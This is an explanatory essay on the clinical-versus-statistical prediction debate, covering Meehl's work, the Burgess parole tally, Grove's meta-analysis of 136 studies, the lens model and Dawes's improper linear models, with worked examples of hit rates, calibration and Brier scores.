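# Clinical versus statistical prediction, and when human judgement should override a decision rule

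## Two ways of turning facts into a prediction

Psychologists use the term "clinical versus statistical prediction" for a comparison between two ways of forecasting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, someone with experience thinks over the facts of the case and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure, such as a points score, a table or an equation, turns the facts into a forecast. Parole boards, hospitals, banks and universities can use either method. The earliest direct test known to Grove and Meehl (1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*) dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a simple tally of facts about Illinois prisoners with the opinions of prison psychiatrists. The debate takes its name from a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist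 at the University of Minnesota.

Meehl returned to the subject in 1957 with a paper titled *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* In one case in the paper, a formula gives a veteran named Jones a 0.75 chance of responding to therapy. The staff have doubts based on facts the formula does not include, but they still have to decide what to do with him.

If the staff set the number aside, talk Jones over and conclude that he will do badly, they have made a clinical prediction, which is one that people reach by weighing the facts informally. The term applies to loan officers and admissions committees as well as doctors. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl kept the definition vague on purpose. It includes whatever goes on in a specialist's head, even steps the specialist could not clearly explain. Writers on hiring and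 university admission now tend to say "holistic" where Meehl said "clinical", as Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) do in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*.

The 0.75 is a mechanical prediction, meaning that it comes from a fixed procedure. According to *Clinstix*, a set of university course notes (Vrieze, 2016), the test is whether the same facts always produce the same answer. If a psychologist on the staff lowers 0.75 to 0.6 on a hunch, the process is no longer repeatable, so 0.6 is a clinical prediction even though it started from a formula's result.

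Statistical prediction, also called actuarial, is mechanical prediction whose rule is based on recorded frequencies of past outcomes. Jones's 0.75 is statistical if it reflects how often earlier patients with similar facts responded. Recht's example of a mechanical rule that isn't statistical is eligibility for a tax credit, which depends on fixed cut-offs for income and expenses, not on records of past outcomes. Many writers in this debate use "actuarial" loosely for any formula, which does little harm because the contrast they care about is between a fixed procedure and human judgement.

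### From a forecast to a decision

To decide whether to treat Jones, the clinic needs both the predicted probability of 0.75 and a threshold above which it offers therapy. A prediction and a threshold together make a decision rule, and a person overrides the rule by departing from its recommendation in a particular case. For the same patient and the same formula, whether refusing therapy counts as an override depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the rule recommends therapy for Jones, and staff who refuse it are overriding the rule. If the threshold is 0.8, the rule recommends against therapy, and the doubting staff agree with it.

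So people can disagree with a decision rule while fully accepting its forecasts. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* describes a model that estimates the risk that treatment is failing to suppress a patient's virus. Its developers fixed two kinds of threshold in advance. The first, for programmes that put a high priority on missing nobody, was set so that the model caught at least 95% of the true cases in the data used to build it. The second, labelled "capacity-first", flags roughly the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk. A patient in the middle of the risk range could be flagged under the first threshold but not the second, even though the forecast is the same.

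Clinicians sometimes object that their job is to change what happens to people, not to forecast it. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone who chooses a treatment expects it to change the likely outcome, and that doing nothing is also a choice with expected results. Staff who turn Jones away have therefore made a prediction about him, even if they don't state it.

As Recht reconstructs it, Meehl's question applies only when there is a short list of possible outcomes and someone can put the facts into a form that a procedure can use. Examples include whether a patient will respond to treatment and whether a prisoner will reoffend. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended problems.

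### Collecting facts and combining them

In 1954 Meehl distinguished the kind of data from the way of combining it. People often merge the two when they hear "formula versus expert", picturing test scores on one side and human insight on the other, but either kind of data can be combined either way. A psychologist who forms an impression from a patient's personality test scores is combining numbers clinically, while a parole board combines biographical facts mechanically if it looks up a prisoner's life history in a table of past outcomes.

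An expert's judgement can be one of the inputs to a statistical prediction. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. None of its 30 items was a psychological test. Some were largely factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Psychiatrists supplied these impressions, but the prediction came from adding up the items' weights.

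*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) summarises a 1972 study by Einhorn that shows why the distinction matters. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable. They rated each slide on nine features they thought relevant, then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings had a modest but real relation to survival. The pathologists had evidently seen something useful on the slides but lost it when they combined the features in their heads. This is an argument for having pathologists rate the slides and a formula combine the ratings.

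The distinction is not always sharp. Suppose a therapist rates Jones from one to five on "overall impression" and the clinic adds that rating to its formula. The rating could be treated as a fact about Jones or as the therapist's own combination of the facts. Dawes and colleagues concede that it is not always clear where recording ends and integration begins, because nearly every input to a formula depends on some human perception and coding. For most purposes, a prediction counts as mechanical if a fixed procedure produces the final forecast, however much human judgement went in earlier.

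The staff could therefore test whether doubts like the ones they have about Jones belong in the formula. They would record such doubts in a standard form for every patient, wait for outcomes, and check whether the doubts predict them. If they do, adding them to the formula would help with future patients, but it would come too late for Jones, who needs a decision now.

### Keeping score

An invented example illustrates most of the terms commonly used to measure how good a prediction was. Suppose the clinic tests its rule by treating 100 veterans regardless of their scores, and 60 respond. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is then 60%. Of the 66 veterans who scored above the threshold, 52 responded. The other 14 are false positives, because the rule predicted a response that did not occur. Of the 34 below the threshold, 8 responded anyway, and those are false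 negatives.

| | Responded | Did not respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the threshold (66) | 52 | 14 (false positives) |
| Below the threshold (34) | 8 (false negatives) | 26 |

The rule was right about 52 + 26 = 78 veterans, so its hit rate, the share of correct forecasts, is 78%. That figure alone makes the rule look better than it is, because predicting "will respond" for every veteran would have scored 60%. The hit rate also counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a wasted course of therapy and a veteran left without help are different harms and may not be equally bad. As the threshold rises, the number of wasted courses can only fall or stay the same, and the number of veterans left without help can only rise or stay the same.

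Calibration measures how well a formula's probabilities match outcomes, before any threshold is applied. If a formula is well calibrated, about three in four of the veterans who get 0.75 should respond. *External validation of binary machine learning models for pain intensity perception classification*, a study of models that classify pain from brain recordings, reports that developers rarely check calibration. If Jones gets therapy and does not respond, the staff will feel vindicated, but even if the formula is perfectly calibrated, about one in four patients with his score will not respond.

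### What makes a comparison fair

A formula can look more accurate than it is when tested on the cases used to build it, because it has been fitted to chance patterns in those cases as well as real ones, and the chance patterns will not recur. Meehl's 1954 ground rules therefore required testing a formula on new cases, unless it was so simple or its sample so large that the problem hardly arose. Dawes and colleagues call this one of the two most important ground rules. The other is that the expert and the formula should have exactly the same data.

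Researchers have often broken that second requirement, nearly always by giving the expert more information. Dawes and colleagues note that the expert's facts and those in the formula may be separate, identical or partly overlapping, or one set may contain the other. In the great majority of studies, the two sets are identical or the expert has everything in the formula and more. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, for instance, an equation predicted students' college grades from an aptitude test and their high-school record. The counsellors predicting the same grades had both of those, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about each student's home and habits, and an interview.

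In their review of 136 studies, Grove and Meehl included a comparison only if both sides had the same information or one side's was a subset of the other's. The formula never had more information than the expert in the studies they included. They also required both methods to make predictions about the same people, so they excluded some studies that had let clinicians reserve judgement on hard cases while the formula had to predict for everybody.

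An extra helping of facts for the expert makes the results lopsided as evidence. When the formula wins anyway, the result is solid, because the expert had every advantage. When the expert wins, there are two explanations and no way to choose between them. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a 1989 study in which a scoring system for intensive-care patients, APACHE-II, did worse than a specialist doctor. The doctor had seen the patients, taken their histories, examined them and gone through the laboratory results and X-rays. Perhaps the doctor was better at weighing evidence. Perhaps the doctor simply had more of it, and a formula with the same findings would have done as well or better. (A later version of the system, APACHE-III, did outperform such judgements about which patients would survive to leave hospital.)

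The expert's extra knowledge therefore contaminates a scientific test of which method combines facts better, but it is central to the clinic's question. The staff have private information about Jones, meaning facts that the formula doesn't include, and they want to know whether it is worth acting on. If experts beat a formula only because they have more facts, that is still a reason to consult an expert. The studies in which the expert had extra facts are closest to the staff's situation, so they deserve more attention than the strict ground rules would give them.

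### Why "we use both" does not settle it

Grove and Meehl argue that when a formula and a practitioner's judgement disagree about a particular case, the practitioner has to choose between them. Many practitioners consider this choice artificial because they consult both and find them complementary. Grove and Meehl agree that the two are complementary in research, where people get ideas from case histories and statistics, and each can improve the other. But if an equation predicts that a dental school applicant will do well, and the dean's committee predicts the opposite from the same file, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Grove and Meehl add that in most settings the two methods disagree in a sizable share of cases.

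The practitioners do have a better version of their reply, which is to average the committee's forecast with the equation's. One business study that Dawes and colleagues cite recommended "50% model and 50% manager". *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a more elaborate hybrid that weighted human and algorithmic forecasts partly by how accurate each had been in the past. On questions such as the future price of petrol in Nairobi, the hybrid beat human forecasters working alone. The same paper criticises, with some justice, most studies in the clinical-statistical debate for never testing hybrids, because they were designed to find out which side was better and not how good a forecast could get.

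But a hybrid with fixed weights is itself a mechanical prediction, with a human opinion among its inputs. If the dean instead decides in each case how much to trust the equation, the result is a clinical prediction with an equation among its inputs. Either way, one of the two methods produces the final prediction. If the clinic adopted a hybrid and it gave Jones 0.68, the staff could still doubt that number because of what they know about Jones, just as they doubted 0.75.

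The choice of method matters in practice only when the two disagree, and the staff then need answers to two questions. The first is what counts as "better". In nearly all the research it means better on average over many cases, and Recht argues that this choice of measure strongly influences which method wins before anyone makes a forecast. The staff, however, are deciding about one patient. The second question, from Meehl's title, is when to use their heads instead of the formula. Comparison studies have found that the formula usually does as well as the experts or better, but Jones may be an exception. His case may contain something as decisive as a broken leg, or the staff may just be more confident than they should be, and they have to judge which before they know how he will turn out.

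## What the comparison studies found

### Parole in Illinois

Writers on this debate usually start with Burgess's 1928 study of Illinois parolees, but they disagree about how many parolees and psychiatrists it involved. Recht describes 1,000 men and two prison psychiatrists, while Grove and Meehl describe 3,000 men and three psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl are right about the number of men. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, counts 1,000 files from each of three institutions, and Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, gives the same total. The figure of 1,000 comes from an error in Meehl's 1954 book. The evidence favours two psychiatrists over three. A passage from Meehl's book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives separate results for two psychiatrists, and Grove and Meehl give no figures for a third.

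Burgess turned 21 facts from each man's file into yes-or-no items. At Joliet prison, for example, 28.4% of parolees violated parole. Men with a record of regular work (12.2%) or irregular work (24.3%) violated less often, so they scored a point. Casual workers (30.3%) and men with no work record (44.4%) scored nothing. Each man's points added up to a score between 0 and 21. Of the 68 Joliet men with 16 points or more, one violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with four points or fewer.

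Some of the items were matters of opinion. One was a man's "social type", such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well, as Stevenson and Cox (2026) note in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. Vold complained that one man could easily be several of these at once, and doubted that anyone else could sort the same thousand cases the same way.

The psychiatrists sorted the men into likely successes, likely violators and doubtful cases. The table shows how often each kind of forecast was right.

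| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, as Meehl reports it | 76% | 69% |
| Tally, as Recht reports it | 86% | 51% |

Meehl and Recht give different figures for the same tally, apparently because they used different thresholds. Both sets of figures can be worked out, to within a point, from the Joliet scores that Schuessler reprints. Meehl's match a rule that predicts violation for the 110 men with six points or fewer, and Recht's match one that predicts it for the 397 men with nine or fewer. With the lower threshold, the psychiatrists were better at picking successes and the tally was better at picking violators. With the higher one, the tally equalled or beat both psychiatrists at picking successes and violators. The tally also made a forecast for every man,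 while the psychiatrists left an unknown number of cases in the doubtful group.

That is a good result for such a crude method, with two reservations. First, Burgess tested the tally on the same men whose violation rates he had used to award the points. (Grove and Meehl write that expert opinion decided which factors were favourable, but Vold and Schuessler both describe the points as coming from the men's own records.) With a thousand men and equal weights, reusing the same men probably inflated the tally's accuracy only a little. Second, 76% is not much better than the base rate, since about 72% of Joliet parolees kept their parole.

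### College grades and shock therapy

Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades was cleaner, because its equation came from an earlier group of students. Sarbin tested it on 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota, 73 men and 89 women. A clerk used the equation to calculate a forecast for each student, and one of five counsellors, four of whom had doctorates, made another from an interview and a much fuller file.

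Sarbin measured how well both sets of forecasts correlated with first-term grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For women, the correlation was 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counsellors. For men, it was 0.45 and 0.35. Meehl concluded in 1954 that the methods did not differ significantly, but Grove and Meehl later called the men's gap significant. With only 73 men, it is more cautious to treat the result as a tie. Even then, the counsellors' interviews and extra tests gave them no visible advantage over a clerk using two numbers.

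Wittman's 1941 study of shock therapy found a much wider gap. Among 343 patients, Wittman's 30-item scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81%, and the hospital's psychiatrists for about 45%. For the 56 patients who went into remission, the figures were 90% and 52%. The scale did worst with patients who improved only slightly, but it was still more accurate than the psychiatrists, at 46% compared with 34%. Wittman had set the scale's weights by judgement from earlier research, so they were not fitted to these patients.

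The outcome in that study was itself an opinion, which the therapy staff reached at a meeting after treatment. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier forecasts influenced it. If so, the psychiatrists had an unfair advantage, but their predictions were still less accurate than the statistical ones.

### The tallies

By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 comparison studies, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception, a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, as a tie because of an error in its statistics. In his 1957 paper Meehl counted 27 studies, of which 17 favoured the formula, ten were ties and none favoured the clinician. In 1986 he put the total at about 90, with hardly half a dozen showing even a weak tendency in favour of the clinician. Dawes and colleagues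 put it at nearly 140 in 1993.

Meehl's conclusion in 1954 was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He thought it was too early to generalise as sweepingly as Sarbin had. Nearly all the early studies tested predictions of success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness, and only five reported results for each clinician separately.

A tally of wins also doesn't show how large the wins were, and it depends on how the person counting treats ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because formulas usually cost less. Lower cost may be a good reason for a hospital to choose a formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula is more accurate.

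### The 136 studies

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest attempt to measure the gap between the two methods. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies, and Grove and Meehl had summarised it in 1996. The team searched for studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted something about health or human behaviour and reported results for both methods. They found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons. The human judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists, and the mechanical methods ranged from a single cut-off score to early artificial intelligence programs.

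Besides applying criteria about what information each side had, the team excluded any study that reported only "no significant difference" without accuracy figures, because they needed those figures to measure the difference in accuracy. Such studies were probably ties, so excluding them may have made clear wins look more common than they are.

The team converted hit rates and correlations to a common scale so they could be compared, then took the median difference within each study as that study's result. On that scale, the gap between Sarbin's equation and the counsellors is about 0.12 for men and 0.02 for women. If those were the only comparisons in the study, its result would be 0.07.

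The team treated any result within 0.1 of zero as a tie, a cut-off they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to a hit rate of 60% against 50%, or a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50. It amounts to fewer percentage points near the extremes, so at a hit rate of 90% a lead of about five points is enough to avoid a tie. Recht gives the margin as roughly five points in general, which is too small for most of the range.

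By this standard 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the clinician.

Some of the results counted as ties include a real difference. In a 1976 study by Libby, which Dawes and colleagues describe, loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, and a statistical method was right 82% of the time. That gap is 0.097 on the common scale, just small enough to count as a tie, but it would probably matter to a bank.

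Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had no profession or subject in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance combined with the clinicians' extra information, which is a reasonable guess.

Clinicians' experience and years of professional training made little difference to how they did against the formula. Extra information, which they had in most of the studies, didn't help them either. They did worse relative to the formula when the data included a clinical interview. The choice of formula mattered somewhat, with statistically fitted weights doing best and unweighted sums doing less well.

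The split of 64, 64 and 8 is also the result most favourable to formulas. In the full paper, Grove and colleagues report that formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The 1996 summary gives 47% and 6%. Even on the least favourable figures, 33% and 16%, formulas were substantially better about twice as often as clinicians.

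### Later reviews

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found a similar pattern in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*. Recht reports that of the 48 results they compiled, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinicians. The two reviews cover much of the same period and some of the same subjects, so the second is only a partly independent check on the first.

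*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of hiring and university admission. For job performance, predictions correlated 0.44 with later results when a formula combined the data, and 0.28 when experts combined the data in their heads. The experts included people who knew the jobs and organisations well. The gap is larger than the typical one in Grove's review, yet most employers still prefer to weigh candidates informally.

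### Were the experts at their best?

Robert Holt, a psychologist who argued with Meehl over several decades, objected that the studies rarely tested clinicians at their best. Researchers had often asked them to predict things outside their expertise, such as college grades, from whatever data were available. Holt thought a fair test would let clinicians study what success in the setting required and choose suitable measures before making their judgements.

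Meehl had conceded part of this in 1954. He wrote that too little was known about the skill of the clinicians in the studies, and that nobody should treat the guesses of a Bavarian physician, about whom nothing else was reported, as a fair sample of clinical judgement. But he doubted that picking the best clinician would change the overall tally much. In a study by Melton, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three beat it by margins too small to be significant. At Harvard in 1936, one of three members of the dean's office did slightly better than a formula in a sample of 100 students. Meehl pointed out that someone would still have to show that the winners were consistently good and not just lucky that year.

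Melton's counsellors were graduate students, so Holt could fairly have said that their results proved little. Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania provide a better test, because they were experienced officials doing their ordinary job. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1982 study by John Carroll and others of 743 parole decisions in the state. The interviewers read the earlier reports, met each prisoner and rated his prospects. None of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of the main outcomes over the following year. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22.

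That comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers. The board followed their recommendation in all but one case, and the researchers could see how a man behaved on parole only if the board had released him. This made the prisoners who worried the interviewers most more likely to be missing from the test. Researchers now call this the selective labels problem. It affects the formula too, but probably less, since the formula had no part in deciding who was released. The board released about 85% of the men, so the missing cases probably don't account for the whole gap.

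Holt's objection is a good reason to discount some individual studies. To overturn the general result, though, his supporters would need a body of studies in which well-prepared clinicians beat formulas, and the eight exceptions in Grove's review don't amount to such a body.

### Weak outcomes and a narrow field

Many of the outcomes were poor measures of what people wanted to know. Burgess relied on official parole records, and Vold pointed out that a man who committed crimes without getting caught would count as a success. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck traced 510 men who had left a Massachusetts reformatory and found that 80% were still committing crimes five to fifteen years later. They studied a different group over a much longer period, but their finding suggests how much a record of parole violations could miss.

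Random errors in the recorded outcomes make both methods look less accurate and usually narrow the gap between them, so they are unlikely to explain why formulas consistently outperform clinicians, but systematic errors could. If the police watch men with long records more closely, those men will be caught more often for the same behaviour. A formula built on past arrests will then partly predict police attention, which will raise its measured accuracy but not that of a psychiatrist who considers only actual behaviour. This problem is most serious for crime and least serious for outcomes such as survival or bankruptcy.

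The studies also cover a limited range of subjects. Grove and colleagues searched only for predictions about health and human behaviour, and most of the early studies came from psychology. Dawes and colleagues list ten areas in which formulas have done better, including heart attacks, length of survival with cancer and business failure, so the result extends beyond therapists and parole boards. They also acknowledge exceptions, particularly in medicine. In a 1989 study by Sutton, for instance, doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a formula that combined probabilities. The evidence is strongest where somebody has already decided what to predict and which facts to record.

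### What "about 10% more accurate" means

Grove and colleagues report that mechanical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate. Given the scale they used, this most naturally means a gap like the one between 50 and 60 correct forecasts in every 100. Such percentages depend heavily on the measure. Kuncel and colleagues found correlations with job performance of 0.44 for the formula and 0.28 for human judgement, which makes the formula more than 50% better. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in job performance that each method accounts for, about 19% and 8%, and by that measure the formula is more than twice as good.

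A statistical rule can be more accurate than an expert and still be fairly inaccurate. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, reported that Illinois had been using parole prediction since 1933. Ohlin and Duncan later examined 22 published parole tables and found that they reduced errors by an average of only 16%, compared with predicting the more common outcome for everyone. Schuessler describes a test of hunches that a prison official, Ferris Laune, collected in the 1930s by asking inmates to judge how other inmates would do on parole. When researchers checked 110 of those cases around 1950, Burgess's method had done slightly better than the hunches, but neither had done much better than predictions based on the overall rate.

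The studies also did not measure whether people made better decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes this point about medicine, where psychologists have compared forecasts of risk but not judgements about which treatment would be best for a patient. The best treatment also depends on what the patient wants, so a doctor who forecasts risk less accurately than a statistical rule but understands the patient's wishes could sometimes choose a better treatment.

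A formula can also lead by ten points when the expert is right in many of the cases where they disagree. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no forecasts the formula gets 60 right and the clinic's staff get 50. If they disagree on 30 patients, the formula must be right on 20 and the staff on 10. If they disagree on only 12, the formula is right on 11 and the staff on one. The staff's doubts about Jones are much more worth considering in the first case than in the second, although the formula's average lead is the same.

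## Why a rule tends to beat the expert

Formulas have a mathematical advantage over experts when people score forecasts by their average accuracy, and would have it even if the experts were perfectly consistent. Experts also have a psychological disadvantage, because people often judge the same facts differently the second time they see them.

### The arithmetic of an average

Recht sets out the mathematical argument using standard decision theory. Suppose a clinic records the same few facts about every patient. For each patient, a forecaster states a probability p that the patient will respond to treatment. The outcome y is 1 if the patient responds and 0 if not. A scoring function agreed in advance, S(p, y), measures how bad the forecast p was when the outcome was y. The forecaster's result is the average score over all the patients, and lower is better.

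Now sort the patients into groups with identical recorded facts. A fixed rule gives everyone in a group the same forecast. If a share q of the group responded, the group's average score is:

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The overall average weights these group averages by group size, so the best rule picks the best p for each group separately. The expression contains only p, q and the scoring function, so once people have agreed how to score forecasts, the best forecast for a group depends only on how often the outcome occurred in it.

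Suppose Jones belongs to a group of 100 patients, 75 of whom responded. The Brier score, a common scoring function, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625 for each of the 75 patients who responded and 0.5625 for each of the 25 who didn't, an average of 0.1875. Forecasting certain success scores 0 for each of the 75 and 1 for each of the 25, an average of 0.25. If the staff lower the forecast to 0.6 for the whole group, the average is 0.21. Any single forecast for the group averages 0.1875 plus the square of its distance from 0.75, so 0.75 is the best one. Statisticians call a scoring function like this "proper" because forecasting the group's actual rate always gives the best average score.

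Other scoring functions can lead to a different forecast, but the forecast still depends only on the success rate. If the clinic counts wrong yes-or-no forecasts, it does best by predicting success for all 100 patients, which gives 25 errors. An expert who tries to pick out the 25 who will fail, with only the recorded facts to go on, will make 37.5 errors on average. The clinic could also score the harm from its decisions. If a wasted course of therapy is four times as bad as leaving a responder untreated, treating all 100 patients does 100 units of harm and treating none does 75, so the clinic should treat nobody, even though three in four would respond.

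Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that choosing the measure settles which procedure is best. Recht describes the contest between experts and formulas as rigged because its judges score both sides by their averages, and formulas work with averages. Whether averages are the right test for a decision about one person is a separate question. If they are, an expert who uses the same facts as the best possible rule may equal it but cannot systematically beat it.

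Recht goes further, claiming that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition", but this is too strong for the formulas people actually use. The best possible rule uses rates that nobody knows until all the outcomes are in, so a real formula has to estimate them from earlier patients. If the clinic had only three earlier patients in each group and the true success rate was 75%, its forecasts would have an average squared error of 0.25, the same as forecasting certain success for everyone. With 100 earlier patients in each group, the error would fall to about 0.189, very close to the best possible.

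Few clinics have 100 earlier patients for every combination of facts. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no items allow more than two million combinations, and he had data on only 3,000 men. Most practical formulas therefore add up points instead of looking up each combination in a table. Adding assumes that a fact such as a steady work record counts for about the same whatever else is in the file, and the derivation doesn't show that this is true.

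Some errors in the estimated rate are harmless, though, because they don't change the decision. If the clinic's threshold is 0.6 and it estimates the rate for Jones's group as 0.68 when the true rate is 0.75, it will offer him therapy either way. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticizes clinical researchers for usually treating prediction as an end in itself and not asking how it affects the choice of treatment.

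### The same facts on a different day

Experts are also inconsistent. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg listed boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among the reasons. He pointed out that if a clinician gives different answers to the same case on different days, part of the variation must be error, and random error can only make forecasts less accurate.

Experts also differ from one another. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canadian refugee appeals and estimated that even judges with the same approval rate disagree about the right decision for 13% of claimants. Researchers now call both sorts of unwanted variation "noise". A formula has neither, although it can be wrong in the same way every time.

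To separate noise from other reasons for inaccuracy, psychologists use the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. The judge can't see the outcome directly and has to infer it from a set of facts, or "cues", which act as a lens between the two. Researchers fit two linear formulas, each of which multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results. One formula predicts the outcome from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's forecasts from the same cues. The lens model equation then breaks down the judge's accuracy:

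rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

All five quantities are correlations:

- rₐ, called achievement, is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
- Rₛ is how well a linear formula reproduces the judge's forecasts. It is usually called consistency.
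- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and it is high if the judge weights the cues much as the best formula does.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judge's forecasts that the two formulas miss. It is positive if the judge has noticed something real that adding up the cues leaves out.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) link Rₛ to "occasion noise" and Rₑ to "objective ignorance", two terms from the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The match for Rₛ is imperfect. A judge who followed a complicated rule with perfect consistency would also have an Rₛ below 1, because a linear formula couldn't fully reproduce the rule.

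### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Goldberg used this equation to ask whether a judge's forecasts could improve without anyone collecting data on outcomes. He used data from Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the 11 scores in the patient's personality test profile. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores distinguished the two groups, so adding up the scores should have worked badly.

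Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's own ratings, to imitate that psychologist without using the correct diagnoses. The typical psychologist had a G of 0.68, an Rₛ of 0.77 and a C of 0.08, and Rₑ was 0.46. The first part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24, and the second part adds about 0.05. The total of 0.29 is within rounding of the psychologists' actual average of 0.28.

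When the imitation replaces the psychologist, it applies the same weights to every patient, so Rₛ becomes 1. It uses nothing beyond those weights, so the second part of the equation disappears. Its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Perfect consistency raised accuracy by about 0.07, and losing whatever the psychologist saw beyond the weights lowered it by about 0.05.

The formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated in 25 of 29 cases (26 in some later accounts). Goldberg also fitted the formulas to some of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. Formulas fitted to half the profiles were still more accurate 86% of the time, and those fitted to a tenth were more accurate 72% of the time.

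Another result is better evidence that noise was the problem. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average had an accuracy of 0.35. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a linear formula that imitates the average should have less noise to remove, and it did slightly worse than the average, at 0.33. The psychologists as a group had apparently noticed something in the profiles that the formula missed, but in any one psychologist's ratings, noise outweighed the benefit.

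Making a typical psychologist perfectly consistent closed only about a sixth of the gap with the best linear formula, which reached 0.46 on these profiles. Most of the remaining gap came from psychologists giving the scores the wrong weights.

Later reviews agree that imitations usually predict better than the judges they imitate, but disagree about how much better. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results from 259 tasks. The judges had an average accuracy of 0.55 and their imitations 0.64. In many of these tasks, which were run in laboratories, a linear formula captured everything predictable about the outcome, which favours the imitation. The advantage was smaller when the judges had expertise, when they could learn during the task, and when they had to identify the cues themselves.

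In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies that gave judges feedback, reasoning that people rarely get it in real life. The imitation did better than the judge in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Correcting a subset of the results for measurement error raised the overall gain to 0.23, so its true size is uncertain. For experienced professionals, it is safer to conclude that an imitation is about as good as the original or slightly better.

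### Why crude weights work

The success of a model that imitates an expert does not prove that the model captures the expert's wisdom. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this explanation. If the expert's weights contain special insight, they should do better than weights chosen at random.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas for each of five prediction problems. They decided in advance whether each cue should count for or against the outcome, then set the size of its weight at random. They also tried weighting every cue equally, after putting the cues on a common scale so that a test score in the hundreds wouldn't count far more than a grade average between 0 and 4. Dawes calls such formulas "improper", meaning that their weights were not chosen to give the best predictions. The table shows how well each method's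 predictions correlated with the outcomes.

| Prediction | Judges | Imitations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
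| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights matched or beat the judges in every row and about matched the imitations overall. Equal weights beat the judges and the imitations in every row. So the exact weights the experts used added little or nothing, at least in these problems. Some of the figures are shaky. For example, the 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee rests on only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale.

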